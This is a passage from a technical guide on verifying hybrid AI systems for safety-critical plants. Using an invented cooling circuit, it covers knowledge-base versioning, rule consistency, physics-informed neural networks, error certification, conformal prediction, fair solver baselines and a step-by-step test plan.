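The entry should also record units. Suppose a fitter replaces the flow meter with one that reports litres per minute. A flow of 5 kilograms per second now arrives as about 300. If the heat balance treats this as kilograms per second, it predicts a warming of 420 / (300 × 4.2) = 0.3 °C and an outlet temperature of 40.3 °C, and no correction of 5 °C or less would bring that near the restart limit. A check against the ODD, which allows flows of 3 to 6, would catch this mistake. Smaller unit errors can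 stay inside the range, so it is safer to store the unit with every value and have the software reject calculations that combine values whose units don't match.

A second person who knows the plant then reviews the entry. Reading a rule's formal text is a weak check, because reviewers tend to find the meaning they expect. It is better to give the reviewer a list of concrete situations, ask which of them should lead to a restart, and only then compare the answers with the rule's. Once the reviewer approves the entry, it gets a version number. For each release of the system, the team specifies one version each of the knowledge base, the datasets, the network and the software, and tests exactly that combination. This practice would have prevented anyone from running the corrected heat balance in the first section with a network trained against the old one.

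Withdrawing knowledge takes as much care as adding it. If the plant removes valve B, the image network can no longer report that valve as closed, and the reasoner, which blocks a restart whenever a condition is unknown, will block every restart. The team therefore has to withdraw the rule, the predicate and the image labels for valve B in the same release. It should also keep the old version available to investigators, who need the rules that were in force at the time of an accident to explain it.

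### Correct, complete and consistent

A knowledge base is consistent if it never implies both a statement and its negation. A program can prove that a small set of rules is consistent by trying every case, and it can also prove consistency in many of the restricted logics people use to write ontologies. For more expressive logics, no procedure always gives an answer.

Completeness can mean that every combination of inputs to a rule set leads to a defined answer. The test of all 27 combinations proves this for the restart rules. Completeness can also mean that a knowledge base contains everything that matters about the plant. Nobody can prove this, because the knowledge base contains no record of what is missing from it. Engineers can only search for gaps, for instance by walking along the pipes with the valve list or by checking whether the rules would have prevented past incidents.

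Correctness means that each statement is true of the real plant within its stated range. Logic can't prove this either, but inspection and measurement can support it for the cases they cover.

A formal rule can also differ from the sentence it came from. Raveendran Nair Sheela and colleagues give a rule that should reject any notice that lacks either a start time or an end time. As printed, it rejects only notices that lack both, so it accepts a notice with a start time and no end time. Another rule should mark a runway as closed when a notice closes it, but the printed version marks the notice itself as closed. The runway then has no recorded closure, so a default rule in the same paper treats it as open. Both errors may just be misprints. Neither rule contradicts the definitions printed around it, so a consistency check would miss them. Testing the rules on a notice that has only a start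 time and on a closed runway would reveal both errors.

Adding definitions that seem unnecessary helps the automatic check catch more errors. If the knowledge base also stated that every closed runway is a runway and that no notice is a runway, the misplaced "closed" would produce a contradiction that a program could find.

### When a missing fact counts as false

If the knowledge base contains nothing about an obstacle on the runway, a reasoner using the open-world assumption treats the obstacle's presence as unknown, while one using the closed-world assumption concludes that there is no obstacle. Ontologies normally follow the open-world assumption, and rule languages often follow the closed-world one. A system that uses both can therefore treat the same missing fact as unknown in one component and false in another.

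Hybrid MKNF (minimal knowledge and negation as failure) is a language that combines ontologies and rules. Its rules distinguish between conditions that are known to be true and conditions that are not known to be true. In the variant that Raveendran Nair Sheela and colleagues chose, each statement is true, false or undefined. Their example is a rule that counts a runway as operational if no closure and no obstacle is known. They reject the obstacle condition as unsafe because it treats a lack of evidence as confirmation, and they replace it with the stricter condition that the runway is known to have no obstacle. They keep the closed-world condition for closures, which is defensible as long as the authorities issue a notice for every closure, which nobody does for every object that falls on a runway, and every notice reaches the system.

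The restart rules of the cooling circuit raise the same problem. A plant manual might contain the sentence "Do not restart while valve B is open." A programmer could turn that into a rule that permits a restart unless the system knows that valve B is open. If a dirty camera lens leaves the position of valve B unknown, this rule permits the restart. The rule gives the wrong answer in only one of the 27 combinations (valve A open, predicted temperature low enough, valve B unknown), so a few sample tests would probably miss the error. The designers should therefore state what a missing value means for each predicate, and allow "missing means false" only where somebody is responsible for keeping the list complete.

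Contradictory or incomplete notices are harder to handle. Raveendran Nair Sheela and colleagues want the assistant to disregard them and tell the pilot that they are invalid. But deleting an incomplete closure notice would be dangerous because, with no closure on record, the default rule would count the runway as open. Their method therefore keeps two versions of every statement, roughly "there is support for this" and "nothing refutes this", and gives a definite answer only when both hold. The defective notice still supports the closure, which is enough to prevent a definite "open". The system instead reports the runway's status as contradictory, so a person can investigate.

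The method is not yet ready to support a safety argument. The researchers assume that their translation preserves the meaning of the original rules, and they plan to publish a formal proof. They measured speed and memory use on standard benchmarks but have not tested whether the assistant gives pilots the right advice on real notices.

### Checking records against physical relations

Physical relations can also help find errors in data. Basciano, Antenori and colleagues (2026), in *NeSySpec*, built a neuro-symbolic program that checks the published specifications of aircraft, such as mass, dimensions and performance, using 12 relations between the fields of a record. One relation is that the aspect ratio of a wing equals the square of the wingspan divided by the wing area. For a jet with a span of 34.1 metres and a wing area of 122.6 square metres, that gives 9.48, and a record with a very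 different aspect ratio must contain an error. Each relation has its own scope; the check of thrust against weight, for example, applies only to turbofan aircraft. If a record lacks a field, the program skips the relations that need it and lists them as unchecked.

Most of the relations are approximate, so the program learns how much deviation is normal from the records of 44 training aircraft and from copies of those records to which the researchers added errors. When a record fails, the program reports the relation with the largest violation. It then changes one field at a time to find which change would make the record consistent again, and proposes a corrected value.

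The researchers used 107 aircraft types and kept 16 of them, from nine families, for testing. In one test, they altered records until a separate checker, built on the same physical relations, detected the error. NeSySpec identified a violated relation in 94.2 percent of these records, against 79.5 percent for Fellegi-Holt, a classical method of statistical data editing. This test is favourable because it includes only errors that such relations can reveal. In the other test, they altered fields by 5 to 80 percent, whether or not a checker would detect the change. Among records with one altered field, NeSySpec found that field in 59.3 percent. A method that looks for the smallest set of fields to change, and picks at random when several sets are equally small, found it in 30.6 percent.

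The second test is closer to practice, but its errors are also artificial. About a third of the altered records in that collection (613 of 1,810) broke none of the relations under generous tolerances. No physical check could have found those errors, however good the program, so a record that passes may still be wrong.

The program also raised false alarms. On records that were correct or contained only slight noise, 7.4 percent of its checks reported a violation, compared with 2.0 percent for a neural network trained on the same relations. Most of the false alarms came from known simplifications in two relations rather than errors in the data. One relation calculates the lift in cruise as if the aircraft still had its full take-off weight, and the other estimates the aircraft's range using values shared by a whole class of aircraft.

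The proposed corrections also need a human check. In one example, the researchers lowered an aircraft's thrust from 192.2 to 160.2 kilonewtons. NeSySpec identified thrust as the altered field but proposed 204.6 kilonewtons, about 6 percent more than the true value. Basciano and colleagues describe such a proposal as a value to cross-check.

### When data and knowledge contradict each other

The team can check every training record from the cooling circuit against the heat balance. Records and equation may disagree because an instrument drifted, someone mislabeled a record or tampered with the data, the plant changed, or the equation left something out. The pattern of disagreement often shows whether the records or the equation is wrong, though the disagreement alone does not.

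Suppose the records show the water leaving 2 °C hotter than the heat balance predicts when the flow meter reads 5 kilograms per second. Three explanations fit that figure equally well, but they lead to different values when the meter reads 3:

| Explanation | Excess at a reading of 5 kg/s | Excess at a reading of 3 kg/s |
|---|---|---|
| The heat balance omits 42 kW of heat | 2.0 °C | 3.3 °C |
| The flow meter reads 0.45 kg/s too high | 2.0 °C | 5.9 °C |
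| The outlet thermometer reads 2 °C too high | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |

If the flow meter is faulty, the true flow is 2.55 kilograms per second when it reads 3. The water then warms by 420 / (2.55 × 4.2) = 39.2 °C, while the heat balance based on the meter reading gives 33.3 °C. If the plant has only run at 5 kilograms per second, the records cannot show which explanation is correct, and someone has to run it at a lower flow or check the instruments directly.

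The team should settle which case applies before training. A correction network trained only on records from a flow of 5 will learn to add 2 °C in all three cases. The designers want that correction if heat is missing from the equation, but if an instrument is faulty, the network has learned the fault as though it were physics, and its predictions will become wrong when a technician repairs the instrument.

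Records that violate the equation are better set aside than deleted or used for training. Deleting them removes evidence that the equation might be wrong, and any later test on the remaining records will pass whether or not the equation is right. A person responsible for both the data and the knowledge can then decide how to resolve the conflict and write down the reason. Where an independent measurement is possible, it should outweigh both the records and the equation. For instance, someone can check a flow meter by collecting the water for a minute and weighing it.

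### Rules drafted by language models

A language model can turn a plant manual into hundreds of draft rules in minutes. Thales's advice on using AI for requirements suits these rules equally well. Thales accepts that AI tools may write requirements or check them, but recommends against using AI for both. A person, or some other means dissimilar to the tool, should validate the tool's draft, because otherwise the same flaw could affect both the draft and its check. A second language model may not be dissimilar enough, since both models may have learned the same misreading from similar texts.

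Basciano and colleagues tested a language model as a checker. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the physical relations in words and asked it to examine the altered aircraft records. It named a violated relation in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with 94.2 percent for NeSySpec in the same test. Much larger models might do far better, so the result shows little more than that developers should measure their chosen model on the actual task.

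The approval has to come from someone who knows the plant and is responsible for its safety. A software engineer can confirm that a draft rule is well formed but may not know that valve B is sometimes out of the camera's view. Drafts like the dangerous version of the valve B rule should be expected, because that version closely follows the manual's wording. The reviewer needs to see the source sentence beside the rule, along with the results for all 27 combinations. If reviewers can properly examine 20 rules a day, no more than 20 a day can enter the knowledge base, however many the model drafts.

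Under EASA's principle for tools, such a review may also mean that the developer does not have to qualify the language model. Qualifying it would be harder for now because, as Thales notes, there is still no standard for qualifying AI tools.

### What a change sets off

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented vessel lowers the highest permitted water temperature from 90 to 85 °C. How much work this change requires depends on where the team used the old limit.

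The plant in this example also has an early-warning network, which the engineers trained on simulated runs to tell safe developments from unsafe ones. They labelled 100,000 runs as safe because the water stayed below 90 °C. In 4,000 of these, it peaked between 85 and 90 °C. Now that the limit is 85 °C, those 4,000 labels are wrong. The network has learned to call such runs safe, so the team must correct the labels and retrain it. A short program can correct the labels if each record includes the peak temperature. If the engineers stored only the word "safe", they have to repeat the simulations to find out which labels to change.

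The test set needs the same correction. If it came from the same simulations, about 4 percent of its safe cases have outdated labels, and a perfectly retrained network would appear to fail on them.

In the circuit described in the first section, the 90 °C limit is only in the guard, so no network needs retraining. But the guard will now trip in those 4,000 runs, which are 4 percent of the runs it used to let pass. Simulated runs usually contain much more overheating than real operation does, so the team should replay records from real operation to see how often the change would interrupt the plant. If a network has also learned the limit and the team changes only the guard, an operator may see a "safe" output from the network at 87 °C while the guard shuts the plant down.

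Change-impact analysis means finding every place that a change affects. Searching the software for the number 90 would find the guard but miss the labels, which contain no number. The "used by" line of each knowledge entry therefore has to list the labels and the trained models that depend on them.

The analysis also determines how much of the W the team has to repeat. Thales considers it infeasible to go through the entire process for every rapid update, and gives the example of a system that recognises military vehicles, whose opponents can change their camouflage overnight. It calls for research with the approving authorities on how to weigh faster updates against safety. Until they agree on a method, a shortened process is only as good as the dependency records behind it, since a missing link means a skipped test. For the cooling circuit, the analysis might lead to this list:

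| Change | Work it triggers | What can normally stay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, used only in the guard | Guard tests, replay of operating records to count trips, new operator instructions | All networks |
| Lower limit, also used for training labels | The work above, plus new labels in the training, validation and test sets, retraining, and both Vs for the early-warning network | Image network, heat balance |
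| Antifreeze in the coolant | New specific heat with its range of validity, new ODD parameter, retraining of the correction network against the new heat balance, joint release | Image network |
| A third valve | New predicate and rule, new labelled pictures, retraining of the image network, tests of all 81 combinations of four conditions | Heat balance and correction network, if the normal flow stays the same |
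| New wording of a rule with the same intended meaning | Tests of all combinations, comparison with the old rule's answers | All networks and datasets |
| New camera | New test pictures, check of the ODD, retraining if the network misses its target | Rules, heat balance |
| New flow meter with a different unit | Conversion to kilograms per second, interface tests, calibration against the old meter | Correction network, if the converted readings agree |
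| New target computer | The second V: conversion, repeated tests, running time and memory | Datasets, approved knowledge, trained models |

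## Building and verifying the coupling to a physical model

Several of the changes in the table above end with a retrained network. The coupling between the network and the physical model then determines what the engineers must verify and what the physics still guarantees. Four couplings are common, and each has a short formula that shows how much an assessor may rely on that coupling.

The invented cooling circuit needs one addition for this. Its heat balance gives the temperature at which the water settles, but suppose the engineers also want to predict how the water warms up after a restart. The jacket around the vessel holds 500 kilograms of well-mixed water. Every second, 5 kilograms leave and fresh water at 40 °C replaces them, so the temperature T closes one hundredth of its remaining gap to 60 °C each second:

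dT/dt = 0.01 × (60 − T)

### Four couplings and their guarantees

In a physics-informed neural network (PINN), the network itself stands for the solution of the equation. It takes the time t and outputs a temperature u. Software can calculate the network's derivative exactly, so engineers can insert the network into the equation and compute the residual, r = du/dt − 0.01 × (60 − u). Training then minimises

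loss = average of (u − measurement)² + λ × average of r²

The first average covers the times with measurements, and the second covers any times the engineers choose. The weight λ sets how much a violation of the equation counts. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) uses no measurements and penalises only the residual and a wrong starting value. Training can also fit an unknown physical parameter, such as the vessel's heat output, though the fitted value may not keep its physical meaning.

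In a PINN, the equation is a soft constraint. Suppose the measured temperature settles at 62 °C but the equation predicts 60 °C. For a final temperature u, the loss is (u − 62)² + λ × (u − 60)², with the constant factor absorbed into λ. The loss is lowest at 61 °C when λ = 1 and at 60.2 °C when λ = 9. Neither value satisfies the equation or matches the data. A PINN's construction therefore guarantees nothing about its outputs.

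A learned correction leaves the physical model intact and adds a term to its result:

prediction = physical model + 5 × tanh(h)

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) calls the use of machine learning to improve simplified physical models "model fusion" in its project description *Hybrid models by integrating physics and AI for safety-critical applications*. The correction here never exceeds 5 °C, because tanh lies between −1 and 1 whatever the network's raw output h. The guarantee this limit provides depends on where the correction enters the model. Suppose the engineers instead added the correction to the rate of warming and limited it to 0.05 °C per second. At a flow of 5 kilograms per second, the water renews itself at a rate of 5/500 = 0.01 per second, so the correction could shift the settled temperature by up to 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 °C. At a flow of 3 kilograms per second, the renewal rate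 falls to 3/500 = 0.006 per second, and the same limit allows a shift of 8.3 °C.

An exact-constraint layer changes the network's outputs so that they satisfy a law. Suppose a network estimates how the pump's flow F divides between the vessel (a) and an open bypass (b). The two must add up to F, so the last layer removes half of any excess from each:

a′ = a − (a + b − F)/2  and  b′ = b − (a + b − F)/2

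If the network estimates 4.4 and 0.9 and F is 5, the layer outputs 4.25 and 0.75. The outputs sum to F whatever the network estimates, apart from rounding, but individual values can still get worse. If the true flows are 4.4 and 0.6, the layer halves the error in the bypass flow but adds an error of 0.15 to the vessel flow, which the network had estimated correctly. As long as the law and F are right, the combined error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) cannot grow, and here it falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

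Engineers often use such constructions for the conditions at the edges of a problem. Tanaka and Yatabe describe the form u = a + t × h(t), which equals the starting value a at t = 0 for any network h. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, needed a solution that repeats in space, so they gave the network the sine and cosine of the position instead of the position itself. In both cases, the differential equation between the edges remains a soft constraint.

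The fourth coupling replaces a slow simulation S with a fast learned surrogate s. Usually the engineers run the simulation for many inputs and train the network to reproduce the results:

loss = average of (s − S)²

Surrogates are appealing because they are fast. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) cites an equation for the spread of contaminants in groundwater that takes a conventional solver about 60 seconds per query and a physics-informed neural network 0.0027 seconds. A surrogate's error against the real plant is at most its error against the simulation plus the simulation's own error. This formula does not limit the surrogate's error against the simulation for inputs between or beyond the training cases.

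Many surrogates advance a simulation one step at a time and use their last output as the next input. If a surrogate adds an error of up to 0.1 °C at each step and enlarges the existing error by 5 percent, the total error can reach 20.9 °C after 50 steps. If a second surrogate adds the same error at each step but shrinks the existing error by 5 percent, its total error stays below 2 °C. A test of single steps would give the same result for both surrogates.

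### Training that misses the solution

Training a PINN can fail even when the network is large enough to represent the right solution. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan et al., 2021) reports that PINNs trained on convection, in which a flow carries a pattern along unchanged, learned the solution for slow flows but failed for faster ones. The residual term made the solution hard to find during training. Errors fell by up to one or two orders of magnitude when the researchers started with an easy version of the equation and made it harder step by step, or when they predicted one short stretch of time after another.

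Five years later, plain training still fails on textbook problems. Tanaka and Yatabe tried the logistic equation, which describes a population that grows from 0.5 towards a ceiling of 2, and training often produced a wrong curve. This is probably because a population of zero also satisfies the equation, so a network that drops quickly to zero and stays there violates the equation only briefly, near the start. They added a penalty for solutions along which small disturbances would grow on average, and repeated the training 100 times for each penalty strength. With a strong enough penalty, nearly all runs came within 10 percent of the true curve.

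That remedy assumes the process is stable. In a vessel where a reaction can run away, small disturbances really do grow, and the same penalty would steer training away from the dangerous solution engineers most need to predict.

### Why a small residual can hide a large error

After successful training, the residual may be small at every point the engineers checked but still large between those points. Mukherjee and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the correct solution is zero everywhere, but the approximation is zero at each training point and rises to one almost everywhere else. Adding more points doesn't help if the approximation becomes steeper to match. A proven limit on the network's steepness prevents it from doing so indefinitely.

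Something similar happened with the groundwater PINN mentioned above. Eiras and colleagues found a largest squared residual of 0.0011 with 10,000 random test points and 21.09 with a million. An assessor who had stopped at 10,000 points would have approved a network that badly violates its equation in a small region.

Even a residual that is small everywhere does not settle how far the prediction is from the solution. Let E be the size of that error and δ the largest residual. The network satisfies the equation except for the residual, and the true solution satisfies it exactly. Subtracting one from the other shows that two things change E: the residual adds at most δ per second, and the equation itself enlarges or shrinks the error already present. If there is no error at the start and existing errors grow at a rate of at most L,

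E ≤ (δ/L) × (e^(Lt) − 1)

If they shrink at a rate of at least k,

E ≤ (δ/k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

In the invented circuit, errors shrink at a rate of k = 0.01 per second because the flow keeps replacing the water. With a residual of at most 0.01 °C per second, the error after 500 seconds is at most (0.01/0.01) × (1 − e^(−5)), or about 1 °C.

Now suppose the vessel contains a reaction that speeds up as it warms, giving off 42 kilowatts more for every degree. The flow carries away only 5 × 4.2 = 21 kilowatts more per degree. The remaining 21 kilowatts heat the 500 kilograms of water, which take up 2,100 kilojoules per degree, so errors grow at 21 / 2,100 = 0.01 per second. With the same residual and duration as before, the bound is now e^5 − 1, or about 147 °C. A residual that stays at +0.01 throughout produces exactly this error, so the bound is not overly conservative.

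A residual therefore means little until someone has worked out how the equation propagates errors at every operating point. At the circuit's lowest permitted flow of 3 kilograms per second, k falls to 0.006, and the same residual can eventually produce an error of 1.7 °C.

### Bounding the error over a whole domain

Hillebrecht and Unger extend this reasoning to linear equations in both space and time in *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025), continuing work they began in *Certified machine learning* (2022). Their bound adds the error in the starting state, the residual over time and the error at the spatial boundary, with each contribution growing or shrinking at a rate determined by the equation. If the residual is constant and there are no other errors, the bound can reduce to the two formulas above.

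For heat flow in a rod, the rate could be derived exactly, and the bound closely followed the true error of a small network. Leaving out the errors at the ends of the rod would have substantially underestimated the total. The harder case was a slow, viscous flow around a cylinder. Nobody can derive the constants for that shape by hand, so they were calculated on finer and finer meshes and estimated from the values towards which they seemed to converge. The bound stayed above the difference between the PINN and a conventional solution. But because it uses estimated constants, an assessor should treat it as a good error indicator, not a proof.

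The method also needs the size of the residual everywhere, which sampling cannot supply. ∂-CROWN, from Eiras and colleagues, computes a guaranteed upper limit on it. It encloses each curved function in the network between two straight lines and carries these limits through the layers, first for the output and then for its derivatives. This upper limit holds for every input in a region but is usually far too loose, so the program splits the region where the gap between the limit and the sampled values is widest, and repeats this up to two million times.

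The researchers applied it to four published types of PINN, each with time and one dimension of space as inputs, and ran it on a laptop:

| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Largest squared residual in 10,000 samples | In 1,000,000 samples | Guaranteed limit | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (simplified fluid flow) | 8 × 20 | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 5 × 100 | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
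| Allen–Cahn (separation of alloys) | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 7 × 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

These networks are tiny by current standards, and training the first three took less than half an hour each. Checking the groundwater network took about as long as 40,000 runs of the conventional solver it was supposed to replace, although the two timings come from different computers. The limits also apply only to the residual. The Allen–Cahn network has a large worst-case residual, yet its average error against a reference solution was 0.0079, so a large residual doesn't prove that a prediction is bad overall.

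Mukherjee and colleagues turn a limit on the residual into a limit on the error. They first certify the residual limit with existing verification tools, then multiply it by a stability constant, which is the most error that each unit of residual can cause in that equation. For the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat conduction, for example, the error is at most an eighth of the residual limit plus the error at the boundary, or 0.0321/8 + 0.00002 = 0.0040. The actual error was 0.0018. The solution never exceeds 0.051, so the guaranteed limit is about 8 percent of its largest value.

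The slowest step for each of their partial differential equations took between 34 and 80 minutes. Comparing this with the earlier days or weeks overstates the improvement, because most of the newer networks are of a simpler kind in which training adjusts only the output layer, and the newer version of the Allen–Cahn equation has much smoother solutions than the one used to test ∂-CROWN. The bounds are also looser on difficult problems. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the larger of the two certified limits was 54 times the actual error in the mildest case and 190 times in the stiffest, where fast and slow changes occur together.

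Tanaka and Yatabe avoid stability constants by training two further networks, one to stay below the true solution and one to stay above it. A curve that starts no higher than the true solution, and always rises more slowly than the rate the equation gives at each point on the curve, can never overtake the solution. The reverse holds for the upper curve. A program then checks these inequalities over whole intervals of time, rounding every calculation outwards so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof. Training took minutes and the final check a few seconds.

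Failed checks can also indicate the size of a PINN's error. For the logistic equation, nearly all attempts succeeded with a permitted distance of 0.016 on each side, at most a quarter did with 0.008, and none did with 0.004, which suggests that the underlying PINN's error was between 0.004 and 0.008. For another equation, the method bounded the time at which the solution goes to infinity between 1.9375 and 2.005. But all three test problems had a single unknown that depends only on time. A real cooling circuit with several temperatures and pressures would need more theory as well as more computing.

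Some safety arguments need only an inequality. Control engineers prove that a system returns to its resting state by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path the system can take. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) shows that a one-sided bound on the residual is enough to make a learned function a valid Lyapunov function, even if it differs from the exact solution of the equation. Such a bound is easier to achieve than an accurate simulation, and engineers can use it to show that a plant's controller is stable.

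Two other papers address gaps in this work. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) argues for lower bounds on the error as well as upper ones. If the upper bound is 5 °C, the network may be inaccurate or the bound may be loose. A lower bound of 4 °C would show that the network is inaccurate, while one of 0.1 °C would not settle which explanation is right. Minimising the residual point by point does not guarantee convergence everywhere, so *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) proposes tying the learned solution to a conventional grid, with certified rules for moving from the grid points to the continuous domain.

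### Wrong equations and unfamiliar conditions

All these certificates measure the distance to the solution of the written equation, but the plant may follow a different equation. If the circuit contains the antifreeze from the first section, a PINN could have a certified residual of zero for the old heat balance and still predict 60 °C for water that settles at 64 °C. Exact layers have the same weakness. If the pump's true flow is 5.3 kilograms per second but the meter reads 5, the layer described above will adjust two correct estimates of 4.4 and 0.9 so that they sum to 5, making both wrong.

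Engineers should therefore split the permitted error. The requirements allow 2.5 °C for the heat balance and its network together. If the warm-up prediction must meet the same limit, engineers might reserve 1 °C for error in solving the equation, which they can bound by calculation, and 1.5 °C for the difference between the equation and the plant, which they can find only by taking measurements on the plant.

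The couplings behave differently outside the conditions covered by the data. A PINN trained for the first 500 seconds may not follow the equation at 600, since training never penalised the residual there. A learned correction is constrained only by its limit. At a flow of 3 kilograms per second, the missing heat in the earlier example calls for a correction of +3.3 °C. A network trained only at 5 kilograms per second could output −5 °C there, making the prediction more than 8 °C too low. That output is within the structural limit, which is far wider than the requirement. A surrogate has no such limit unless the engineers build one in. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) report serious concerns about learned solvers' accuracy under new parameters, numerical stability and handling of chaotic systems.

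### Uncertainty estimates and their coverage

Where no proof is available, engineers can attach a margin to each prediction, for example by training several networks from different random starting points and using the spread of their outputs. The spread measures how much the networks disagree, which can be very different from how wrong they are. If five correction networks learn from records of the same faulty flow meter, all five will wrongly add about 2 °C and the spread will be close to zero.

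Conformal prediction, a more careful method, sets the margin from errors on records that the engineers kept out of training. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (n + 1) × c, rounded up, where n is the number of records and c is the wanted coverage. The second requirement for the circuit is that the water settle no more than 2.5 °C above the prediction in 499 of 500 cases, so c is 0.998. With 499 records, the rank is 500 × 0.998 = 499, so the margin is the largest error. If that error is below 2.5 °C, the margin meets the requirement. With fewer than 499 records, the method cannot give a finite margin at this coverage.

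The guarantee holds for any network, provided that future cases come from the same distribution as the records. It fails when the coolant or the pump changes. It also fails if the 499 records are one-second readings from a single restart, because such readings amount to little more than one observation.

Even when the mix stays the same, the coverage is only an average over all cases. Suppose 1 in 100 requests comes at a very low flow. The method permits misses in 0.2 percent of all requests, so if every miss occurs at low flow, the margin is wrong for 20 percent of low-flow requests. Calculating a separate margin for each range of flow would fix this, but it takes 499 records in each range. Plants that restart 50 times a year won't have that many, so most would have to come from a test rig or a simulation, and the simulation's errors would carry over into the margin.

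### Comparison with an ordinary solver

Verifying a learned solver takes enough work that engineers should first ask whether they need one. The published evidence on that question is poor. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that use machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compare its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 favourable comparisons (79 percent) used a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful and 14 were fair.

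Their two rules for a fair comparison are easy to apply. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver can also run much faster on a coarser grid, so timing a rough learned solution against a very precise conventional one is unfair. The second is to use a conventional method that is efficient for the equation being solved.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the studies with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the conventional method beat the learned one. The most cited article in their review had reported a speed-up of about 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times. In another study, the learned method went from 24 times faster than the conventional one to 10 times slower. They left PINNs out of the review because they considered it already well known that standard methods outperform PINNs at solving a fully specified equation.

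Negative results also tend to go unreported. Of the 76 favourable articles, 80 percent mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to standard methods in the abstract, compared with 8 percent of a sample of 60 articles on PINNs, for which the comparison would normally have been unfavourable.

The review covers only fluid-related problems in articles available by April 2023. It excludes inverse problems, in which engineers infer unknown causes or parameters from measurements, and McGreivy and Hakim accept that PINNs have had some success with those. Judging which methods count as efficient also requires expertise, and others might dispute some of their judgements. But the pattern is too strong for a few disputed cases to overturn, and it matters for safety as well as speed. If a conventional solver on a coarse grid is fast enough, the plant can use a method with decades of error theory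 behind it and avoid certifying a network. A fair account must also include the resources needed to produce training data and for verification, which comparisons of running time leave out.

### A hybrid in service

Weather forecasting offers a tougher comparison, because national and international centres have refined the conventional models for decades. In NeuralGCM, one of the models behind the Indian monsoon forecasts in the first section, a numerical solver calculates the large-scale motion of the air, and neural networks estimate the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the solver's grid. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that NeuralGCM was competitive with the European weather centre's ensemble for forecasts of up to 15 days, and that it used far less computation than conventional models of this type.

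"Neural general circulation models for weather and climate" reports that its model, NeuralGCM, does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations of motion would hold in a warmer world, but the networks learned the small-scale processes from the climate of recent decades. Coupling the networks to a correct physical model therefore did not keep them accurate in conditions absent from their training data.

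An earlier fluid solver from a team with the same lead author as NeuralGCM also shows why the baseline matters. It is among the ten solvers that McGreivy and Hakim retested, and its reported 80-fold speed-up became a slight slowdown against a stronger conventional method. This doesn't count against NeuralGCM, which was compared with a strong baseline from the start, but a buyer should not assume that success in one application carries over to the next.

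### A test plan in order

Cunha and colleagues consider predictive performance alone insufficient for engineering use. The tests below therefore start with the parts where an error can make all later results meaningless. They assume that units and input ranges are already correct, and they use the invented circuit's warm-up prediction as the example.

1. **Test the equation without the network.** Compare it with plant measurements from independent instruments at several flows, including the lowest. If it misses by more than the 1.5 °C reserved for it, correct the equation, or decide explicitly that a learned correction will make up the difference.
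2. **Run the best conventional solver.** Coarsen its grid or lengthen its time steps until it is only as accurate as the requirement demands, and measure its speed. For a single equation like the one for the circuit, an ordinary solver needs a tiny fraction of a second, so the project should stop here and use it. The remaining steps apply where that is too slow or the equation is incomplete.
3. **Train many times.** Use different random starting points, count the runs that fail, and record the worst result along with the average. A method that succeeds in 60 of 100 runs will need a dependable way to recognise the other 40 each time the plant retrains its network.
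4. **Try to break the exact constraints.** Feed extreme and random inputs to the converted network on the target machine, and check that every correction stays within its limit and every sum comes out right to within rounding. A single violation means that the software does not implement the structure on which the proof depends.
5. **Bound the residual between the test points.** At a flow of 3 kilograms per second, the 1 °C reserved for solving the equation permits a residual of 1 × 0.006 = 0.006 °C per second. If the engineers test every 10 seconds and can prove that the residual changes by at most 0.0004 from one second to the next, it can rise by 0.002 between points, so the largest tested value must not exceed 0.004. Without such a proof, they need a method like ∂-CROWN or have to treat the result as an estimate.
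6. **Check how errors grow.** Work out the rate for each operating point, and start the model from slightly wrong temperatures to see whether the difference shrinks as calculated. If errors grow anywhere in the operational design domain, limit the length of the prediction and restart it regularly from fresh measurements.
7. **Measure the complete hybrid on new plant data.** Report errors and coverage separately for each range of flow and inlet temperature. Run the physical model alone, the network alone and the two together on the same cases. If the hybrid is no better than the physical model, remove the network.
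8. **Leave the familiar range on purpose.** Hold back all records from one range of flow, retrain, and test on that range. Then simulate faults such as a flow meter that reads 5 when the true flow is 2.5, and record how wrong the prediction becomes and whether anything in the system reveals it. The sizes of these undetected errors are what the designers of the guard need to know.

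## Building and verifying the coupling to symbolic knowledge

In the physical hybrid, a small error in the network usually shifts the predicted temperature by a degree or two. Errors in a neuro-symbolic system are usually more serious because the network passes true-or-false predicates to the reasoner. If the network misreads one valve, the reasoner can permit an action it should have refused. Verifying that the predicates mean what their names suggest is much harder than verifying that the reasoner applies its rules correctly, especially if nobody labelled the valves in the training pictures.

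The examples below use the invented cooling circuit and an invented standby line with two valves in a row, C and D. Operators should open both or close both, so an alarm sounds if exactly one is open.

### Ways to join a network to rules

The most direct way to couple a network to symbolic rules is to train it on pictures in which people have labelled every predicate. For a new picture, the network gives one probability that valve C is open and another for valve D. Thresholds turn each probability into true, false or, in the middle range, unknown, and the reasoner applies its rules to the result. The decision therefore always follows from the reported predicates. Engineers can also test the network and the rules separately, because neither was used to build the other.

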